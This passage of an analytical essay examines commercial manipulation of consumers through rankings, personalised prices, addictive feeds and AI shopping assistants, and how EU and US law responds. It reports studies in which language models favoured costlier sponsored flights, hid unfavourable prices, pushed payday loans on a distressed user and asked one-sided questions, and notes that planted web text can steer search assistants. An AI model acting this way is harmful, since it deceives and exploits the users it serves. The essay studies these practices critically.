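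After the researchers revealed which books they had sponsored, the share of people who kept their book fell by about 5 points in each version with persuasion, by 3.2 points in the neutral chat and by an insignificant 1.2 points in search. About a third had kept their book at first, so roughly one in seven of them gave it up after learning about the persuasion. Some may have realised they did not want the book, while others may have rejected a good one because they resented the manipulation. Either way, they seem to have objected to how they had come to choose it, which supports Susser and colleagues' view that a threat to autonomy can be a harm even without a clear economic loss.

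### How often do models favour sponsored products?

The persuasive models in the e-book experiment had explicit instructions to promote certain books. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models only a hint. They told each model that it worked for a flight-booking site with sponsoring airlines, and had it advise a customer choosing between two flights with similar schedules. The sponsored flight cost almost twice as much as the other.

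Most of the 23 models put the sponsor's interests first in many of the situations the researchers tested. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended the more expensive flight 83 percent of the time. GPT-5.1 brought up a sponsored alternative in 94 percent of cases where the customer had asked for a different airline. Qwen 3 Next left out the prices in 24 percent of cases where comparing them would have made the sponsor look worse.

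*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the tests on ten models with downloadable weights and two older OpenAI models. The ten downloadable models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9 percent of the time on average, ranging from 17 to 81 percent. The average rose to 71 percent when a second language model classified the same replies, so these figures depend heavily on how replies are classified. Most of these models are smaller or older than those behind the main assistants of late 2026, so the rates are better evidence that the problem is common than of how large it is today.

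In tests of GPT-3.5, one of the older models, the customer's wealth affected recommendations far more than the site's commission did. The model recommended the sponsored flight about 10 to 15 percent of the time to customers with $500, and about 90 percent of the time to those with $200,000. Raising the commission from 1 to 20 percent made almost no difference. The model apparently treated the higher fare as acceptable for anyone who could afford it, but even a rich customer gains nothing from paying at least $500 extra for a comparable flight. The result resembles price steering, although nobody had told the model to show richer people more expensive products.

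In the most troubling test, a user described being in financial distress, and the models had instructions to promote three sponsors, all of them payday lenders. The ten downloadable models named a lender or this type of loan in 95.8 percent of trials, and the two OpenAI models did so in all 200 of theirs. These counts include replies that advised against the loans, but the researchers found few such warnings when they read a sample.

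OpenAI says it does not place ads near sensitive topics such as health, mental health and politics. Its help page does not list debt among the examples, and some financial companies can advertise if they meet OpenAI's criteria.

### A request that removes the bias

Maier and colleagues also tested how users could reduce sponsored recommendations. Asking the model to first list every flight in a neutral comparison table and then choose the cheapest acceptable one worked best. It reduced the share of sponsored recommendations from 46.9 to 1.0 percent in the ten downloadable models and from 53 percent to zero in the two OpenAI models. Asking the model to act as an independent travel adviser worked less well, leaving the average for the ten downloadable models at about 20 percent.

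For GPT-4o, an instruction from the booking site to serve only the customer reduced sponsored recommendations from 45 to 26 percent, and the user's request worked better than that instruction. Maier and colleagues conclude that teaching people to use AI is the strongest remedy they measured.

The result is useful, but it follows partly from the request, which tells the model to choose by price. The same request would be less helpful for choosing a book, where the cheapest is not usually the best. It also worked because both flights were already in the conversation. If the assistant had left out the cheaper flight, a neutral table would have made an incomplete list look thorough. Users also have to know to ask. Klenk's worry about the hidden-influence view applies here too, since teaching the public to ask can become an excuse not to restrain the companies.

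### Steering through questions

An assistant can also influence a choice through the questions it asks before recommending anything. Suppose a shopper cares most about how fast a kettle boils. One kettle boils faster, the sponsored one is quieter, and both have the same length of cord. The assistant asks whether a quiet kettle or a long cord matters more, but never asks about speed. The shopper truthfully answers that quietness matters more, so the assistant recommends the sponsored kettle, which fits that answer but boils more slowly.

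Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, used simulated shoppers with fixed preferences to test whether the choice of question can steer a recommendation. In each of 40 cases, one model asked a question about two products, the shopper answered honestly, and a second model recommended a product without knowing which one had a sponsor. The second model chose the sponsored product 40 percent of the time after neutral questions and 70 percent of the time after deliberately one-sided ones. The one-sided questions left the simulated shopper worse off in 12 of the 40 cases and better off in none.

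When Li told the first model only that the platform benefited from one product and that the model should remain helpful, its recommendations did not change. Wu and colleagues' models favoured sponsors after a similarly mild hint, but those models chose the product themselves. Li's study is too small and artificial to show that questions are generally safer. All the cases followed the same simple pattern, no real people took part, and the harmful questions came from an instruction to ask them.

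The study does show why this kind of steering would be hard to detect. Li had another model check 20 of the conversations that included one-sided questions. It rated every final recommendation as consistent with the shopper's answer, even though five of the shoppers ended up with a clearly worse product. The same model did identify the questions as one-sided when it assessed them separately. Auditors would therefore need to examine the whole conversation, but they still would not know what a real shopper cared about and never got to mention.

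### Who can influence a buying agent?

A buying agent, which compares and purchases products on a person's behalf, could free people from several weaknesses that rankings exploit. It can read the ninth page of results as easily as the first, and it is not rushed or lonely when it shops. It can also request a comparison table that most shoppers would not think to ask for.

Companies have begun to build the systems that agents need to complete a purchase. *A Decision-Centered Reference Architecture for Trustworthy Agentic Commerce* (2026) describes two shared standards for such systems. Under one, the Agentic Commerce Protocol, the agent and the seller exchange order details through software, while the seller keeps its own payment processing. The paper also notes that shopping agents remain limited and that their performance depends on the model and platform.

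Other parties can still influence an agent that nominally works only for the user. Its developer may earn a commission from some sellers. The shop controls the order in which the agent sees products and can add its own endorsements. Advertisers can reach the agent through the outside tools it uses, some of which now serve advertisements. *Ads for Agents* (2026) examines this practice. Sellers write the product descriptions that the agent reads.

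Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured how sellers' descriptions influenced the choices of seven language models in 113,472 trials. They asked each model to choose between two closely matched headphones or coffee machines, after adding one sentence to one product's description, such as a claim that over 10,000 customers had chosen it. They then raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. The price increase measures how much the sentence was worth to the seller.

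At equal prices, six of the sentences each won at least 95 percent of the time, but their worth ranged from 1.6 to 21.4 percent of the price. For a €50 kettle, the seller could charge 80 cents more with the weakest of the six before losing its advantage, and €10.70 more with the strongest. One of the strong effects came from stating how many buyers keep the product instead of how many return it, which conveys the same facts.

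Some of this influence is rational, since true sales figures are some evidence of quality, but the models had no way to check the figures. The audit did not test human shoppers, who also respond to bestseller claims, so it cannot show whether agents are easier to influence than people. Several of the models, such as GPT-4o, were old by late 2026.

The models also chose the first product they saw more often than the second. Ursu's hotel data suggest that people click on the first few results mainly to save effort. That is unlikely to explain the choices of a model comparing two short descriptions, so the top position may keep an advantage when people delegate to an agent, but for a different reason.

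Sellers may also try to influence agents more aggressively. Buecheler and colleagues cite research in which specially written web pages made commercial search assistants promote one seller's products and discredit its competitors'. Each seller has a reason to try this, but as more of them do, the assistants recommend all of their products less often. Many people's agents may run on the same model, so a seller who finds text that works on one of them can probably influence the others too, without having to persuade each customer separately.

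### Manipulating a person through their agent

If a false bestseller claim leads an agent to buy a €60 kettle when an equally good one costs €50, the user loses €10. It is less clear whether the seller has manipulated the user, who never saw the claim.

When the agent only makes a recommendation and the user approves it, the seller has deliberately led the user to believe, mistakenly, that the €60 kettle is the better choice. On Noggle's account, this should count as manipulation even though the false claim passed through an agent, just as a man can manipulate his rival by lying to the rival's adviser.

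When the agent buys the kettle without asking, the user may form no belief about it. The seller has exploited a weakness in the software, but Susser and colleagues' definition of manipulation concerns weaknesses in how a person decides. Read strictly, that definition would let a seller avoid the charge by targeting people's agents. It seems better to treat the agent as part of how its user decides, since the user chose to delegate the decision and bears the result.

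But a company can wrong a user without manipulating them. A buyer's estate agent who secretly takes money from the seller betrays the buyer, even if the buyer's own reasoning is flawless. A developer does much the same if it lets undisclosed commissions affect what its buying agent purchases. The user has no list to scroll through or "Sponsored" label to notice, and uses the agent to avoid having to check.

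A seller's intentions can also be hard to establish. Many sellers test different descriptions and keep whichever sells best, without knowing whether people or agents are responding. By Baron's standard, such a seller becomes reckless once it learns that a sentence works mainly because agents overvalue it. But the seller may never learn this, because an agent's purchase can look the same as a person's in its sales records.

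## What do the rules forbid or require in each setting?

In the European Union, a marketplace breaks the law if a seller pays it to list a kettle first and it does not tell shoppers. If it lists the kettle first because its own commission on the sale is larger, it mainly has to describe its ranking criteria where shoppers can find them. Most rules on commercial recommendations likewise require companies to disclose what they do and forbid only a few practices outright, many of which involve children or sensitive data. A law that the European Commission proposed in November 2026 would add more bans, but the European Parliament and the member states still have to negotiate it.

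### Rankings

The main EU rules on shop rankings are in the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a 2005 law against misleading and aggressive selling that the EU amended in 2019. Its blacklist of practices that are always unfair now includes showing search results without clearly disclosing advertisements or payments made specifically for a higher position. Platforms must also disclose indirect payments, such as when a seller agrees to a 15 percent commission instead of 10 percent in return for a higher position.

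A standard commission that every seller pays does not count as such a payment, even if it leads the platform to favour expensive kettles. Shoppers then depend on another duty in the same directive. A platform that lets people search for products from several sellers must tell them the main parameters behind the ranking and how important these are relative to other parameters. Commission income that strongly affects the order is presumably a main parameter. But the platform does not have to publish its formula, and, as in the earlier example, even a small weight on income can put the worse of two kettles first.

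The Digital Services Act adds a similar duty for all online platforms, including social networks. They must explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions. Grisse regrets that the explanation does not have to appear beside the recommendations. Very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must also offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling.

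That option gives users limited protection. It removes personal data from the ranking, but the platform can still favour products that earn it more, so a shop can show everyone the €60 kettle first. The option is more useful against price steering that relies on personal data.

These ranking duties do not cover a shop that sells only its own stock, and they probably do not cover a film service that only licenses its catalogue. Their customers have to rely on the general ban on misleading omissions. General bans can be effective. Trivago's A$44.7 million penalty came under Australia's ordinary consumer law, not a special rule about rankings.

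### Prices set for one person

Since May 2022, online sellers in the EU have had to tell consumers before a purchase when they have personalised the price by automated decision-making. They do not have to say how they set the price or whether other people pay less. The duty does not cover prices that change for everyone because of demand.

New York has had a similar law since November 2025. Sellers whose algorithms use personal data to set a price must display the notice "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data" in capital letters. As Groundwork Collaborative objected, shoppers cannot tell from the notice whether the price is a good one.

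Some governments restrict personalized pricing itself. China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since 2021, prohibits companies from using automated decisions to impose unreasonable differences in price. How much this forbids depends on what counts as unreasonable. In 2026 Maryland passed a law against using shoppers' personal data to charge them more for food. The effect of such a law depends on how it treats discounts, since a shop could get round a ban on personal surcharges by raising the price for everyone and sending out personal vouchers.

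The US has no federal law specifically about personalised pricing. The FTC's *Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026), published on 19 August, explains how the commission would apply its existing powers against unfair and deceptive practices. It acknowledges that Congress has not given the commission authority to prohibit personalised pricing outright. Where consumers reasonably expect a price not to depend on their data, the commission wants sellers to disclose clearly

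- that the price is personalised,
- the basis for the personalisation, and
- the types of data they used.

Telling a shopper that a price is "specially selected" would probably be misleading, because it leaves out too much. It would probably be enough to say that the price is based on an estimate of what the shopper is willing to pay, and that the estimate comes from purchases made from the same shop through the same account, if that is accurate and complete.

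The commission says that hiding personalised pricing can be deceptive, because people who assume that everyone pays the same do not think to shop elsewhere or browse privately. It can also be unfair, which in American law requires a substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. The commission's examples include a hotel that charges more because a guest seems to be going to a funeral, a grocer that charges more for milk because several children live in the household, and a retailer that raises its online price when the customer is in its car park.

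Even a final version of the statement would not bind the commission or anyone else. The commission would still have to prove in each case that a company had broken an existing law. The duty to disclose also depends on what consumers expect, so it could weaken as personalised pricing spreads. Shoppers who have seen personalised grocery prices for ten years may no longer expect to pay the same as their neighbours. The commission already accepts that prices for insurance and credit vary with the customer.

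### Feeds that are hard to leave

No EU law in force specifically prohibits addictive design. The Commission has instead used the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the serious risks their services create, including to users' well-being. In February 2026 it preliminarily found that TikTok had breached the Act through features such as infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and its highly personalised recommender system. The finding is not final, and TikTok can respond to it. The Commission is also examining Snapchat's design, according to Stanciuc's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

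In the United States, the pressure on platforms has come from lawsuits. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in a case brought by a young woman who had used Instagram and YouTube since childhood, and awarded her $6 million. In the same month, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for breaking the state's consumer protection law, in a case mainly about children's safety and what Meta had told the public about it.

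The damages in Los Angeles were tiny for companies of this size, but thousands of similar claims were pending. A jury's verdict also gives the companies no clear rule, because it decides whether they harmed one person through negligence, not whether autoplay is lawful or how long a feed may be.

### Advertising to people in difficulty

Under the Digital Services Act, online platforms may not use profiling to target advertisements at users they know with reasonable certainty to be minors. They also may not target advertisements at anyone using profiling based on sensitive data, such as health, religion or sexual orientation. With each advertisement, they must provide easily accessible information about the main criteria used to decide who sees it.

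Grisse considers the ban on using sensitive data hardly effective, because she reads it as covering the data that go into a profile but not what a platform infers from them. A platform is not allowed to use a record of someone's illness, but it might be able to infer the illness from purchases and searches. Debt is not on the list of sensitive data.

The table applies the EU rules now in force to the earlier example of a tenant who is three months behind on rent and sees a loan advertisement while reading the news.

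| Rule | Does it prevent the advertisement? |
|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, ban on targeting by sensitive data | No, because financial data do not count as sensitive |
| General Data Protection Regulation | Only if the company lacks valid consent or another legal basis for using the data |
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, ban on aggressive selling | Probably not, because on Grisse's reading merely showing an offer puts no pressure on the tenant |
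| AI Act, ban on exploiting vulnerability | Only if the system distorts the tenant's behaviour and significant harm is at least reasonably likely |

The AI Act comes closest to a ban on manipulation as philosophers understand it. Since February 2025 it has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

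Unlike Grisse and most of the philosophers, the Act does not always require an intention to distort behaviour. The effect is enough, which matters for systems that learn from clicks, since they may distort behaviour without anyone intending it. But the ban requires significant harm, which is much more than most commercial recommendations cause. A shopper who overpays by €35 for a kettle has not suffered significant harm in any ordinary sense, and neither has someone who watches videos for an hour too long. Small harms can add up over time, so the ban might apply to a system that repeatedly led a gambler to bet, or to one that sold ruinous loans to people in debt. The preamble also says that common and legitimate advertising practices that comply with the law are not in themselves harmful manipulation.

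The Act bans emotion recognition at work and in education, with some exceptions. Elsewhere, it generally allows companies to read customers' emotions for marketing, but requires them to tell people when they use emotion recognition. Its definition of emotion recognition covers only systems that use biometric data, such as a face or voice, so it excludes a system that infers stress from what someone types or from their scrolling at 2 a.m.

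### What the Digital Fairness Act would add

The European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. The Commission's explanation of the proposal, *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), notes that the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive predates the data and attention economy, subscription-based digital services and in-app purchases. The act would replace the directive with a regulation, which applies directly in every member state. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) points out that the act would also cover unfair selling offline, despite its name.

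The change to a regulation also affects enforcement because the Commission can enforce only rules that apply directly, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The Commission could then itself investigate infringements that are widespread across the EU and fine companies up to 6 percent of their worldwide turnover. Under the proposal, the law would apply 12 months after entering into force, which the blog considers short given how many websites and apps companies would have to redesign. The law should apply in full by 2030 at the latest, according to *Digitalregeln* by Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues (2026).

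**Manipulative interfaces.** Article 10 would prohibit any trader from designing an online interface in a way likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. The Digital Services Act already has a similarly worded rule, but it applies only to online platforms and excludes practices that consumer and data protection law already cover. A blacklist would prohibit ten tricks in all circumstances, including false claims that stock is low, pre-ticked extras and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. The Commission could extend this list without new legislation.

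It is unclear how much of this would apply to rankings. A shop's list of kettles is part of its interface, so a shop that ranks them to exploit hurried shoppers is arguably designing the interface to manipulate them. But the ten blacklisted tricks mostly concern buttons, notices and menus, which are easier for an inspector to see than a ranking formula.

**Profiling-based advertising and prices.** Under Article 12, the bans on profiling minors and using sensitive data for advertising would also apply to traders that are not online platforms. Article 13 would prohibit personalised prices based on profiling if they are reasonably likely to cause harm and the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor or vulnerable. Neither article would require traders to collect more data to find out whether a consumer is a minor or vulnerable.

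As in the gambling cases, this gives companies a reason not to find out whether their customers are vulnerable. A shop could train a system that raises prices for people who rarely leave home, without recording that any of them is ill. The shop would know that they accept higher prices but could deny knowing that they were vulnerable.

The proposal also changes who counts as vulnerable. The current directive refers to infirmity, age and credulity. The new definition adds any misfortune or circumstance serious enough to impair a consumer's judgement. Sibony and colleagues welcome the recognition that anyone can become vulnerable through personal circumstances. But Grisse concluded that a mood is not serious enough to qualify under almost the same phrase in the existing rules on aggressive selling. If the new definition is read the same way, it might protect someone who has just lost a job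 but not someone who is temporarily stressed.

**Addictive features.** Under Article 17, services would have to let users switch off features that encourage compulsive or excessive use, such as autoplay, endless scrolling, streaks that reward daily visits and certain interactions with AI. *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) reports that the term "addictive design" has not appeared before in the operative part of an EU legislative text. The term also appears in the KIDS Act, a separate September proposal on children's online safety.

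Under EU consumer law, a practice is generally unfair only if it is likely to lead consumers to make a transactional decision they would not otherwise have made. Such a decision is usually about buying or paying for something, but Article 3 would clarify that continuing to use a service also counts. Sibony and colleagues say this would confirm an interpretation of the existing directive that has emerged over the years.

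The clarification matters most for free feeds. Under it, a feed that keeps someone scrolling after they have had enough would affect a transactional decision even if it sells them nothing. The same would apply to a film service that automatically starts the next episode. The proposal differs on this point from Grisse, who exempts choices that create no contract.

**Games.** The proposal would require games to show the real-money value of items priced in virtual currency, and to keep that currency off by default for minors until a parent approves it. Stanciuc reports that it would also ban paid loot boxes for under-18s and let every player disable them. Developers would have to disclose the odds for loot boxes, and could not sell minors an advantage or faster progress. These rules would not stop a developer from offering its most expensive bundles to adults who already spend the most.

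**AI agents.** The proposal also covers AI agents that buy on a person's behalf. In 2025 Christoph Busch, a professor of European business law, argued that the Act should explicitly regulate them, according to MLex's *Regulate autonomous AI agents under EU Digital Fairness Act, research paper says* (2025). He now welcomes the rules, which are meant to keep consumers in control of automated purchases. That control helps if an agent is about to spend too much, but it would not by itself reveal that the agent had left out a cheaper kettle because its developer earned a commission on another one.

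**Subscriptions.** A free trial could become a paid contract only if the customer expressly agreed when the trial ended. Busch notes that the rule would not apply to trials with a token price, such as €1, so it would be easy to avoid.

### How much of this did Grisse ask for?

In her 2023 study, Grisse proposed four changes to EU law. Every platform, not only the very large ones, should offer recommendations without profiling. Platforms should state their main ranking criteria briefly beside the recommendations and put the details behind a link. The law should forbid recommendations based on real-time emotion recognition, even if users agreed to it when they signed up. Platforms should not use profiling to show users offers of relief from debt or illness unless those users have explicitly asked for them.

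The proposal's general ban on manipulative interfaces goes further than she asked, because it covers more than recommendations. Its articles on advertising are much weaker than what she proposed. An advertiser that targets stressed adults would breach Article 12 only if it used sensitive data. The tenant would still see the loan advertisement, because Article 12 uses the existing law's list of sensitive data, which does not include debt.

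The Commission had considered a broader ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities, but Article 12 does not contain it. The ban was part of the preferred option in the Commission's impact assessment, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog. When the Commission consulted the public in 2025, the problems it listed included advertising that exploits personal problems, financial difficulties or negative mental states, according to Lewis Silkin (2025).

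This is probably the proposal's most important gap. The general prohibitions might still cover some of these advertisements, but a regulator would have to show that each practice manipulated people or distorted their behaviour. But a broader ban would have been difficult to write, because a rule against profiling people in debt could stop a debt advice charity from reaching them as well as a payday lender. Grisse's version avoids much of this problem because it applies only to commercial offers and lets people opt in.

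### Objections from industry and from campaigners

Before the proposal appeared, companies argued that it was unnecessary. According to DIGITALEUROPE (2025), a digital industry trade association, existing law already addresses manipulative design, addictive features and misleading advertising, so a new act would duplicate it. The European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* reports that Apple, Google and TikTok made the same argument.

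The argument is partly right, because existing law probably prohibits many of the ten blacklisted tricks. But *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) argues that they have still spread because regulators have had to establish unfairness through complex legal assessments. A blacklist removes the need for these assessments. The argument is weaker for advertising that targets people in debt, which existing law mostly permits.

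The think tank ITIF (2026) objects to the category of addictive design itself. It points out that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder, and says the Commission could cite no clinical evidence that the features in question cause addiction. It argues that if "excessive" use is the test, an engaging book or television series could also be addictive.

The word "addictive" is stronger than the evidence supports. But an off switch can be justified without a medical diagnosis, because the experiment by Allcott and colleagues is good evidence that many people use social media more than they want to. ITIF's point about particular features is stronger, because the experiment did not test them separately. It is therefore uncertain how much time people would save by switching off any one of them.

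Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for the campaign group European Digital Rights (EDRi), makes the opposite objection, arguing that Article 17 leaves users to protect themselves from features that companies deliberately design and test. She expects that companies will make the controls as tiresome as cookie banners, and that people will then blame the law. The Commission considered requiring companies to switch these features off by default, but rejected the idea, partly because it would disrupt business models and the consumer experience. In the Commission's consultation, 58 percent of respondents who supported EU action on addictive design preferred an opt-in.

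Defaults matter. Few participants in the experiment on X were using the chronological feed at the start, although anyone could choose it. Most people did use the time limits that Allcott and colleagues offered them, but these people had volunteered for a study, and the researchers had put the tool in front of them. An off switch might work better if services had to show it after an hour of scrolling than if it were four menus deep.

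Turning autoplay off by default inconveniences people who like it and are content with how much they use their phones. But they would only have to turn it back on once, whereas people who struggle to stop may have to resist it every evening if it is on by default. This seems a good reason to have those who want the feature change the setting.

In *Digital Fairness Act*, Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) trace manipulative design to business models that depend on engagement. If they are right, companies that have to remove one feature will look for another with the same effect. The proposal is meant to prevent this by prohibiting conduct that undermines the new obligations, but it does not change how feeds earn money.

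### Can disclosure work?

Many of these rules assume that people will make better choices if companies tell them more. This is most plausible when a disclosure corrects a false belief and the person can act on what they learn. For example, someone who learns that a hotel site ranks offers partly by what booking sites pay can sort by price instead, and someone who learns that a shop personalises its prices can check another shop.

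Notices help less when influence does not depend on a false belief. In the e-book experiment, labels and a warning left most of the chat assistant's influence in place. Grisse has similar doubts about notices on advertisements that target people by emotion.

A notice could help the taxi passenger in the FTC's examples who has no competing apps. But another passenger, who pays more for a ride to hospital because of a life-threatening emergency, could do little with even the clearest notice. If an injury is unfair when people cannot reasonably avoid it, the higher fare would seem to be unfair even with full disclosure. The commission has declined for now to take a position on whether fully disclosed personalised prices can be unfair.

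Disclosure can also work when people other than the shopper read it. Instacart ended its price tests within weeks of an audit and the publicity that followed, although probably few of its customers studied the results. Journalists, researchers and regulators read disclosures that most shoppers ignore, and a ranking policy with actual weights would be more useful to them than a short notice because they could check whether the platform followed it.

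For shoppers, the most useful fact about a personalised price is usually how it compares with what others pay. Neither the EU rule nor the FTC's three disclosures would require a shop to disclose this. If a notice told a customer that a €60 kettle costs most customers €52, the customer would know it was worth looking elsewhere. Many shops would probably rather stop personalising prices than print such a notice. Some shoppers might not gain from that, because a shop that returned to a single price could set it at €60.
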